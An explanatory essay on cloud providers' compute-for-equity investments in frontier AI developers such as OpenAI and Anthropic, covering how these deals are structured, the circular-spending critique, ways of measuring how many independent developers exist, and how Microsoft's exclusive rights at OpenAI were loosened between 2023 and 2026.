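# Cloud providers' investments in frontier AI companies and the number of independent developers

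## What are compute-for-equity deals, and why do AI developers sign them?

In a compute-for-equity deal, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) invests in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buy computing power from its investor. Microsoft made such a deal in 2019 with OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Amazon and Google followed in 2023 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three investors also build AI models, so each is a supplier, part-owner and rival of a company it funds. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic are independent competitors or whether the real competitors are the cloud providers that fund them.

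Much of what is publicly known about these contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, which ordered the five companies to hand over documents in January 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study, uses material up to September 2024, and the staff blacked out many names and figures. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson pointed out that the study took under a year and covered only three partnerships. The study is good evidence of what kinds of terms exist, but weaker evidence of which companies have which terms.

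### Developers that own computers and developers that rent them

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. It needs very large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them.

Some frontier developers belong to companies that own data centres. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Meta's AI division uses Meta's own data centres. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). OpenAI and Anthropic grew using rented computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives them as examples of developers that own no large data centres and buy cloud services instead. They have few large providers to choose from, since Amazon, Microsoft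 and Google together hold 65% of the global cloud market.

A developer that owns its computing capacity can decide internally to give more chips to its next model, and can use profits from other businesses to pay for them. A developer that rents capacity has to negotiate for it, often with a company whose own model team wants the same chips. The distinction between owners and renters is becoming less clear, though. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have data centres of its own. SpaceXAI, an owner, now rents capacity to Anthropic.

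### Why the money has to come first

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by running many thousands of chips for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody uses it.

A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that it also pays before anyone knows what the model will be worth. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1bn each and that he expected the cost to rise to $5bn to $10bn in 2025 and 2026.

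Customers pay for inference by use or by subscription, but the developer has to reserve the computing capacity well before they arrive, and they can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes this mismatch using Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The company had committed to at least $475bn of future cloud purchases, much of it owed regardless of use, while many of its customers could cut back or cancel at little or no notice. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4bn on computing to serve customers and $9.7bn, roughly four-fifths of the total, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models that no customer had yet paid for.

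Venture capital can cover such a gap, but the developer still has to find chips. A cloud provider can supply both money and chips. One company in the FTC study believed that only a few developers could improve on the best existing models, and it saw partnerships with cloud providers as an important way to get enough compute to stay ahead. Developers in these partnerships also got discounts, some much larger than certain advertised ones. (Google was publicly offering about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment.) FTC staff could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

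The need for cash has eased, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports the company's first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131bn on hand out of $141bn raised. Yet Anthropic has kept signing enormous compute contracts. This suggests guaranteed access to chips now matters more to it than the investment does, even if that wasn't true in 2023.

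### The parts of a deal

The investor contributes cash or cloud credits. Credits are vouchers for the investor's own services. They cost the investor only what it spends to deliver the computing, and the developer cannot use them to pay salaries.

In return the investor receives some claim on the developer's success, usually in one of these forms:

- Equity, meaning shares in the company. Shares need not carry votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class of stock whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners".
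- A convertible note, which is a loan that turns into shares later, on terms fixed in advance. It lets both sides put off the question of what the company is worth.
- A revenue share, which is a percentage of the developer's sales. It pays out even while the developer is losing money.

A convertible note is a promise of shares, so when a developer's shares rise in value, its liability grows and its accounts record the increase as a loss. Anthropic booked a loss of about $80bn this way in the first half of 2026, as Mowshowitz explains, even though its cash flow was positive.

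The deals also include a minimum spending commitment, a sum the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Small cloud customers pay by the chip-hour and can stop at any time, but large ones negotiate a commitment, typically in exchange for dedicated capacity and better terms. The commitment moves risk from the supplier to the developer, because as long as the developer can pay, the supplier gets its money even if demand for the developer's models falls short.

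The last part of these deals is distribution. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a platform (Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI) where business customers can use models from many developers without leaving their existing cloud. The developer gains a sales force and access to existing customers, and the cloud provider gains traffic. The terms can also restrict the developer. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC examined, the developer could not release a model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, nor keep a substantially better version for its direct customers.

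### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud provider invests $10bn in cash in a developer and receives non-voting shares worth 10% of the company, valuing it at $100bn. The developer commits to buy $8bn of computing from the provider in equal instalments over four years. This computing costs the provider $5bn to deliver, including chips, buildings and electricity.

| | Developer | Cloud provider |
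|---|---|---|
| At signing | $10bn in cash, and an obligation to buy $8bn of compute | 10% of the shares, and a customer bound to spend $8bn |
| After four years | $2bn for salaries, data and everything else, plus whatever it built with $8bn of compute | The same shares, $8bn in sales and $3bn of profit on those sales |
| Net cash from the deal | $2bn received | $7bn paid out (10 + 5 − 8) |

The provider has bought a stake priced at $10bn for $7bn of its own cash. The result would have been the same if it had provided $2bn in cash and $8bn in computing. FTC staff describe the real deals similarly, as investments made to a significant extent by providing cloud services.

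If the developer's value triples, the stake is worth $30bn. If the developer collapses after two years, the provider has taken in $4bn of sales, spent $2.5bn delivering them and lost the $10bn it paid for the shares, so it is down $8.5bn, though it still has the data centre. FTC staff quote an internal document in which one cloud provider said that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the capacity to somebody else or use it itself. Renting it out depends on other customers wanting the chips, which they may not in a slump bad enough to bankrupt a major developer.

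The first three deals followed this pattern in different proportions. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and had reportedly invested $13.75bn by late 2024, while press reports put OpenAI's cloud commitments only in the "billions". Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and reached $8bn the following year, and Anthropic promised at least $4bn of cloud spending in return. Google invested as much as $2.55bn in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more than that, at least $3bn, on Google's cloud.

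### The circular-spending criticism

Critics call this circular because the investor is partly paying itself. In the worked example, the provider can report $8bn of cloud sales, all of which its own investment could have funded. The $10bn it invests does not reduce its reported profit, because it buys an asset, but the $8bn it gets back counts as revenue. Someone looking only at the sales figures would see booming demand for AI computing and could not tell how much of it the provider had financed.

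The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, applies the argument to Amazon, Google and Anthropic. He adds that backing from such large companies reassured other investors, whose money then also went on compute. He also objects that Anthropic's shareholders booked the rise in its value as profit, and he estimates that these gains made up about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. The pattern extends beyond the cloud providers. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, cites the plan under which the chipmaker Nvidia would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI and OpenAI would fill data centres with Nvidia's chips.

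At least one cloud provider has said publicly that the team deciding on the investment was separate from the team negotiating the cloud contract. But based on internal documents, several companies appear to have treated the investment and the contract as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

A better reply is that linking them is harmless if the developer eventually earns enough from outside customers. Baker himself sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also a customer. If the developer in the example earns $12bn from paying users over the four years, the investor's cash supported it until real demand arrived, but if it earns only $1bn, most of the cloud sales were the investor's own money coming back.

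By that test Anthropic did well in the first half of 2026, when its revenue of $16.3bn exceeded the $12.1bn it spent on computing for customers and research combined. Its investors' money also could not cover the contracts it has signed since. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested $13bn by November 2026, while Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110bn. Nearly all of that has to come from somewhere else. The word "circular" describes the deals of 2023 fairly well, but by late 2026 the greater danger is that a developer has promised to spend more than its customers will ever pay it. Williams estimates that Anthropic would need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

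### Who are the poles?

A pole here means an actor that can choose to develop and deploy frontier AI without a rival's consent. This definition allows two readings of the deals.

The developers can be seen as the centres of power, since OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to train and when to release it, while the cloud providers are suppliers with a financial interest in them. The cloud providers can also be seen as the centres of power, because they own the machines needed to train frontier models. Marciniak leans towards the second view. The same few companies act as infrastructure provider, investor, model developer and competitor of their own customers, and he concludes that regulators should look at the whole supply chain and not just count the visible model makers. He grants that rented capacity and openly downloadable models lower some barriers to entry.

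The disagreement is about whether a developer could train and release its next model if a cloud investor objected. That depends on voting rights, exclusivity terms, and how quickly the developer could move its work to another supplier's chips.

The number of independent developers matters because each can decide whether to build very capable AI systems and what those systems are built to do. If there are only a few developers, a handful of executives hold that power with little to check them. But an agreement among many developers to slow down or meet a safety standard has to bind all of them, and a single holdout can undo it. Two developers that both need the same cloud provider's permission are less of a check on each other than two fully independent ones would be.

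Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten firms, because frontier training costs too much for almost everyone except the largest technology companies and those in "compute partnerships" with them. He assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute, and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. He proposes, among other measures, usage reports and audits for the largest data centres to catch undeclared training runs. A cloud provider could report such a run by a developer that rents its computers, but there is no second company to report one when Google or Meta trains a model in its own data centres.

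## How can independent developers be counted?

Belfield's figure of five to ten firms is a simple count. It gives a developer with a tenth of the market the same weight as one with half, and doesn't adjust for whether a developer needs its cloud provider's permission. Economists have a standard correction for size, but correcting for dependence takes more judgement.

### Correcting for size

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares. Competition authorities express shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If four developers had shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI would be 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

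With shares written as fractions, the same sum is 0.30, which means there is a 30% chance that two users picked at random use the same developer.

The effective number is one divided by that sum:

N = 1/Σs²

Here N = 1/0.30 = 3.33, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.33 equal-sized developers. If all four had 25%, N would be 4. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) credits this reading of the index to the economist M. A. Adelman. Political scientists use the same formula for party systems, and a Trinity College Dublin page on it includes a warning against calling the result "the number of effective parties". Likewise, an N of 3.33 does not mean that about three developers matter, since D might be able to train a frontier model even though it has only 10% of users.

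If B buys C, the shares become 40, 50 and 10%, the HHI rises to 4,200 and N falls to 2.38. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the HHI above 1,800 (about 5.6 equal firms), and this merger far exceeds both thresholds.

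But if B only invests in C and rents it computers, rather than buying it, the ordinary HHI stays at 3,000, as if the two were unconnected. Competition economists have a version that adjusts for investors with stakes in several rivals, but it misses any dependence a developer has on a company that owns none of its shares.

### Correcting for dependence

Ecologists have a similar problem. The usual diversity indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six very different animals. *Measuring diversity*, by Leinster and Cobbold, solves this problem with a table of similarities, Z, which has an entry for every pair of species. An entry of 0 means that the two species have nothing in common, and 1 means that they are identical, so the entry for a species paired with itself is always 1.

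The formula carries over to developers if the entries record how far each pair of companies acts as one:

N = 1/(sᵀZs)

The denominator is the sum, over all pairs of companies, of their two shares multiplied together and by their entry in Z. Pairing each company with itself gives the ordinary sum of squares, and every other pair counts twice, once in each order. If the entry for B and C is 0.5 and all other pairs are independent, the sum is 0.30 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and N = 2.78.

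| Dependence between B and C | Sum | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 3.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| 1 (act as one) | 0.42 | 2.38 |

The last row matches the merger because, as Leinster and Cobbold prove, merging two identical species never changes the result. This makes the measure hard to distort through corporate restructuring. If A splits into two halves of 20% each, the ordinary effective number rises from 3.33 to 4.55, although no new developer has entered the market. If the halves have a similarity of 0.9, the similarity-adjusted number rises only to 3.42.

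The entries of Z are judgements. Voting rights, exclusivity terms and the proportion of a developer's compute that comes from one supplier are evidence for them, but no formula turns that evidence into 0.5 rather than 0.3. Leinster and Cobbold accept this about their own measure. In one example, they compare butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. The canopy looks more diverse when they treat all species as unrelated, but the understorey looks more diverse on most settings of the measure when they give species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a value they admit they chose arbitrarily.

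Their defence is that diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about, and that seems right for companies too. B and C might compete fiercely on price even though C could never release a model that B opposed. For a count of poles, the entry should reflect B's power to block C's releases, not their competition on price. Anyone who publishes such a count should also give the range of N over all the entries they find plausible.

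In real deals, dependence often runs one way. C may need B's computers while B could manage without C. Z can record this as 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, but the formula adds the two entries, so N is again 2.78, the same as for two companies that half depend on each other. The direction therefore has to be reported separately.

A shared supplier is harder to account for. Suppose A rents computers to both B and C, and each of those ties has an entry of 0.5. If B and C count as independent of each other, N is 2.0. But A could stop both of them at once, so perhaps the entry for B and C should also be 0.5, even if they have never signed a contract with each other. N would then fall to 1.79.

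The count also depends on how much weight size gets. Leinster and Cobbold's formula belongs to a family with a setting that adjusts this. If all the developers in the example are independent, the result ranges from 4, when every company counts equally, to 2.5, when only the largest matters. Squaring the shares falls in between. Giving large companies more weight makes sense for studying prices. But when the question is who can build very capable AI without permission, a small developer that can do so is a whole pole, and weighting it at a tenth would be misleading.

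### Removing one supplier at a time

A second test does not require shares. Each supplier or investor is considered in turn, on the assumption that it alone stops renting computers to other developers, funding them and selling their models, while continuing with its own models. A developer passes if, whichever company withdrew, it could still train and deploy a frontier model within a year. A developer that passes does not need any single company's consent.

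In the example, suppose A and B own data centres, C rents everything from B, and D rents half its capacity from each of A and B. If A withdraws, D loses half its capacity but can expand at B, and all four developers carry on. If B withdraws, D can move to A, but C has to replace all its chips, adapt its software to the new ones and pay for them without B's money. If C can't do that in time, three developers remain, so the count is three poles regardless of market share.

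U.S. Department of Justice guidance allows US authorities to count significant competitors instead of using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is based on market shares, particularly when those shares are difficult to measure. The withdrawal test adds a condition about whether one company can stop another.

The one-year limit is a judgement, as are the entries of Z. Training takes months, so a year leaves some time to find replacement computers but not enough to build many new data centres. The test can also count too many developers as independent. D passes because A and B never withdraw together, but D could not continue if they did. A developer may find new capacity if it is the only one looking, but three developers that lose the same supplier at once would bid against each other for the same spare chips.

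Losing certain suppliers would eventually stop every developer. In Akimitsu's figures, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If either stopped, existing data centres would keep running, so some developers might pass a one-year test, but all of them would fail a five-year one. This is a serious weakness in the supply chain, but it doesn't show which developers are independent of each other. The test should remove cloud providers instead because, unlike TSMC and ASML, they are competing to build frontier models.

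### Shares of what?

In the worked example, going from no dependence between B and C to complete dependence lowers N by about one. The choice of what to take shares of can matter far more. Akimitsu and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have published figures on five different bases:

| Shares of what | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | about 7 |
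| Model usage on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Documented business ties involving AI chips and computing | about 540 | 18.4 |
| Frontier models released, by organisation, 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Documented business ties involving AI models | about 360 | 27.6 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. The largest developer had 19% of usage there, and no other reached 16%. Akimitsu leaves the smallest providers, which the data group together, out of the sum of squared shares, so the true HHI can only be higher and 8.7 is an upper limit. The figure also covers only one platform at one point in time. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude in the companies' own apps, and customers who pay for a service that makes switching easy probably switch more than most. Chinese models that anyone can download had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter,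 which is not typical of what American businesses buy.

The cloud figure counts suppliers. Akimitsu uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, but much cloud revenue comes from storage and ordinary software, and the chips that Google or Meta keep for their own models bring in no cloud revenue. Google is also in both markets, and some developers rent from the cloud companies. An index calculated separately for each market doesn't capture these ties, so the first two rows don't show that there are seven independent clouds and nearly nine independent developers.

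Cen and colleagues used an AI model to extract business relationships from thousands of public documents, and they define a company's share as its share of those relationships. A routine software partnership therefore counts as much as a cloud contract worth billions. They expect weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Before counting, they had to merge names such as DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini into Google, which amounts to setting some entries of Z to 1.

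The count also depends on the unit chosen. Of the 164 models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. If each country counts as a single actor, those two shares alone put the effective number of actors below 2.5.

### Why counting releases exaggerates the frontier

Akimitsu concludes that the market for models is the least concentrated part of the supply chain. The figure of about 20 is the weakest support for that conclusion, because a release count gives a small laboratory's model the same weight as the best model. Suppose that only four developers can build at the frontier and each releases two models in a year, while sixteen smaller organisations release one each. The effective number of developers is then 18. If the four released only one model each, it would rise to 20, even though no developer's abilities had changed.

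The label "frontier" covers more models than one might expect. Akimitsu's release data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A model well behind the leader can therefore qualify, and one company can hold several of the ten places. 164 models in one year also seem too many to have all met that definition, so the sample probably includes some of Epoch AI's broader categories. One of those, "notable" models, includes any that Epoch AI lists as costing over $1m to develop, whereas Amodei's figure for models in training in 2024 was close to a thousand times that.

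The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models that April, with 453 models between them. Only eight of the developers had a model that gave the best available quality for its price. Even eight may overstate the number of poles, because a cheap model can be the best at its price and still be far less capable than the leading models. The count also doesn't adjust for dependence, so a developer that rented all its computers from another of the eight would still be counted in full.

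## How did Microsoft gain exclusive rights at OpenAI, and how did they end?

Contract terms are some of the best evidence of how far a developer depends on its cloud provider. In 2023, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent computers from anyone else or put a model on another company's cloud. By May 2026, it could do both without consent. Microsoft gave up these rights in three steps. In exchange for the first two, OpenAI promised to buy more from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In exchange for the third, OpenAI gave up its share of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models.

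Microsoft and OpenAI have not published their full contracts. The fullest account of the early versions is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Its officials read internal documents from both companies but redacted many details. The main evidence for the later versions is the companies' own short announcements.

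An application programming interface (API) is the paid channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI.

| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
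|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only | Exclusive, apart from OpenAI's own rights |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it or granted a waiver | API on Azure only | Exclusive |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API on Azure only, with one exception; other products anywhere | Exclusive until AGI; access until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Anywhere, but on Azure first | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

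### 2019 to 2023: a single supplier

Microsoft invested $1bn in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10bn in January 2023. The CMA blacked out the 2021 figure but put the total at $13bn, which leaves about $2bn for 2021. Microsoft did not pay the full amount at the time, and in its annual report for the year to June 2026 it said it had paid $11.9bn, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. The FTC study's figure of $13.75bn probably adds the $750m that Microsoft reportedly put into OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. GeekWire noted that this round was too late to be included in Microsoft's first disclosure of the $13bn.

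Each of the three investments came with a new contract. Under the 2019 contract, only Microsoft could commercialise new technology from the partnership. The 2021 contract allowed OpenAI to do so too, within limits that the CMA redacted. The 2023 contract was to run for about eight years, until 2030. It required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity. OpenAI also had to use Azure for all its other computing and host all its models and services there.

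Microsoft's licence let it build OpenAI's technology into its own products, such as the Copilot assistants in its office software. Because the licence was exclusive, OpenAI could use the technology itself but could not license it to Google or Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI also paid each other a share of what they earned from the technology.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent computers or host a model elsewhere. It also took some deals with other companies to Microsoft first. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA redacted the reasons, so it is not certain that Microsoft stopped it. The other company appears to have built its product using OpenAI's API instead. Microsoft seems to have been content with Apple's plan to put ChatGPT features into its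 devices, and that deal went through.

OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue, but a company that gets all its computing power from one supplier can only train models that the supplier has capacity for. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In 2023, OpenAI met only half of the definition of a pole used here, because it could choose its next model independently but needed Microsoft to train and release it.

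### January 2025: first refusal instead of exclusivity

OpenAI's demand for compute grew quickly, and by 2024 the two companies had to sign supply agreements in addition to the 2023 contract. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal.

OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its business for new computing capacity before going to other providers. If it wanted enough capacity to draw 1,000 megawatts of power, for example, and Microsoft agreed to supply 600, OpenAI could look elsewhere only for the remaining 400. A right like this is weaker than exclusivity because OpenAI can buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft doesn't supply. It still discourages rivals, since a competing cloud provider might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the contract to Microsoft.

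Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This made possible Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $100bn initially. As part of the same changes, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent to buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft wanted to supply it. It also needed consent to run its API on any other cloud. The API restriction probably mattered more for competition. OpenAI could now train a model on Oracle's computers, but a business that called the model from its own software would still be using Azure.

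### October 2025: a 27% stake and $250bn for Azure

OpenAI then planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money on more conventional terms. The existing arm capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and any further profit went to the non-profit that controlled it. Microsoft had some leverage over the plan. In October 2024, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence.

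The two companies settled a year later. In OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), they announced that Microsoft supported the restructuring and would hold roughly 27% of the new company. This stake was worth about $135bn, which values the whole company at about $500bn. Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, in which other investors bought stakes. The 27% is on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which counts every claim that could turn into shares as if it already had.

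OpenAI committed to buy a further $250bn of Azure services, about nineteen times what Microsoft had committed to invest. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could now rent computers from any provider without Microsoft's consent.

OpenAI still had to sell its API through Azure, including any API product it developed jointly with another company. Only US national security customers could get API access on any cloud. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and offer non-API products on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. The companies presented all of these as new permissions, which suggests that OpenAI had previously needed Microsoft's agreement for them.

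Microsoft also gained from the change. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, but not OpenAI's consumer hardware. It kept its rights to model weights, the internal numbers that training produces. With the weights and the software to run them, Microsoft can offer an OpenAI model to its customers without OpenAI's help, even if the two companies fall out. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was due to end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

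The deal that loosened OpenAI's ties to Microsoft also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, leaving it freer to compete with OpenAI. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was releasing its own frontier models by June 2026.

### Amazon invests up to $50bn

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a second large compute-for-equity deal. According to *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (2026), Amazon would invest $15bn at first and another $35bn when certain conditions were met. OpenAI would add $100bn over eight years to its existing $38bn contract with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It also committed to use enough of Amazon's own AI chips, called Trainium, to draw about two gigawatts of power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

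GeekWire points out that earlier terms had been an obstacle to such a deal. Until October 2025, Microsoft had its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies.

Amazon invested as part of a $110bn funding round, alongside $30bn each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Investors valued OpenAI at $730bn before the new money, so Amazon's full $50bn would buy about 6% of the company. OpenAI has committed to spend $138bn with AWS, nearly three times the most that Amazon has promised to invest, so most of the money must come from elsewhere, as at Anthropic.

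Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information. It said that the $35bn would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that sets out the terms, confirms the part about going public. Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes before a listing, but two events oblige it to buy them:

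- OpenAI prepares to list its shares. Amazon must then pay four weeks after OpenAI gives notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its prospectus, whichever is later.
- A "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon must then pay within five business days of being notified, but it blacked out the definition of the event.

It is unconfirmed whether the blacked-out event is AGI. The Information had reported a payment that falls due at AGI. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the deal on television, he said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the event was not AGI, but Altman was ruling out a deal that ends at AGI, which is different from a payment that falls due then.

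Amazon can also avoid paying the $35bn. It does not have to invest while OpenAI is bankrupt or has agreed to sell itself, or if other conditions, some of them blacked out, are not met. Its commitment expires at the end of 2028, or immediately if the two companies end their collaboration agreement, the unpublished contract under which they develop and sell products together. This links the investment to the commercial deal in writing, whereas FTC staff had to infer such a link in the earlier partnerships from internal documents.

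### The dispute over selling through AWS

The collaboration tested the limits of Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. OpenAI and Amazon planned to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" to run on Amazon's Bedrock platform. AWS would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

A stateless API handles each request separately, so if a request depends on an earlier one, the customer's software has to send the earlier material again. A stateful system keeps the context between steps, including an AI agent's memory, files and permissions, so the agent can work on a long task and resume after an interruption.

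OpenAI and Microsoft used this distinction in their *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), published the same day as the Amazon deal. They said that Azure was still the exclusive host of stateless OpenAI APIs, and that any stateless calls arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. They also said that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged, and that its share of OpenAI's revenue had always covered sales through other clouds. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that the legal purpose of the distinction is to place a runtime environment outside an exclusive right that covers only stateless APIs.

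The October announcement had reserved API products for Azure without limiting this to "stateless" ones. The distinction is also hard to make in practice, because an agent with a memory still works by calling a model repeatedly, and each call can look much like an ordinary API request. The arrangements for Frontier were also unclear. According to the joint statement, it would stay on Azure, but OpenAI's announcement with Amazon listed it among the products that the Trainium chips would support.

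Despite the joint statement, Microsoft worried that OpenAI's sales through AWS could breach their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, gives this as the immediate reason for a new negotiation. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly handled the talks themselves. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft did not sue.

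A long dispute with Microsoft could have cost OpenAI the remaining $35bn of Amazon's investment. If Microsoft had blocked the AWS products and the collaboration agreement had collapsed as a result, Amazon would no longer have been obliged to invest that money. The agreement's termination terms are secret, so it's hard to say how likely this was.

### April 2026: exclusivity ends

The two companies announced new terms on 27 April 2026 in OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026). OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could grant similar rights to Amazon or anyone else.

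Microsoft and OpenAI used to pay each other a share of their revenue. According to The Decoder, Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a percentage of its own revenue. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* puts that percentage at 20% as well, though neither company gave the rate in its announcements.

Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in April, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft. OpenAI's payments continue at the same percentage until 2030, up to a total limit that the companies did not disclose. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI.

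Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the deal as a trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and stopped sharing its revenue from them. OpenAI gained access to customers who already use AWS or Google Cloud and do not want to move. Microsoft keeps more of each sale but now competes with other sellers of the same models. It also gained some certainty, since OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI.

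David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks that Microsoft can now choose the best models to offer its customers, while OpenAI has to be among the best to attract cloud providers. He seems right about Microsoft, which had already invested $5bn in Anthropic, but he understates what OpenAI gained. Before April, OpenAI could not offer its ordinary API on AWS except to US national security customers, however good its models were.

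### What still ties OpenAI to Microsoft

Microsoft is still a large shareholder in OpenAI. om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) found a stake of about 27% in Microsoft's accounts for March 2026, and Microsoft gave the same figure for June. This is a little surprising, because a 27% stake would have fallen to about 23.5% if OpenAI had issued all the shares in its $110bn funding round and Microsoft had bought none. One likely reason is that investors had not yet paid for many of the shares, since most of Amazon's money was conditional and SoftBank and Nvidia planned to pay in three instalments. Microsoft also had an option to join the round. Unless it buys more shares, its percentage should fall as the rest of the money arrives.

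A stake can rise in value even if its percentage falls. At the $730bn valuation, 27% of OpenAI would be worth about $197bn, compared with $135bn in October 2025.

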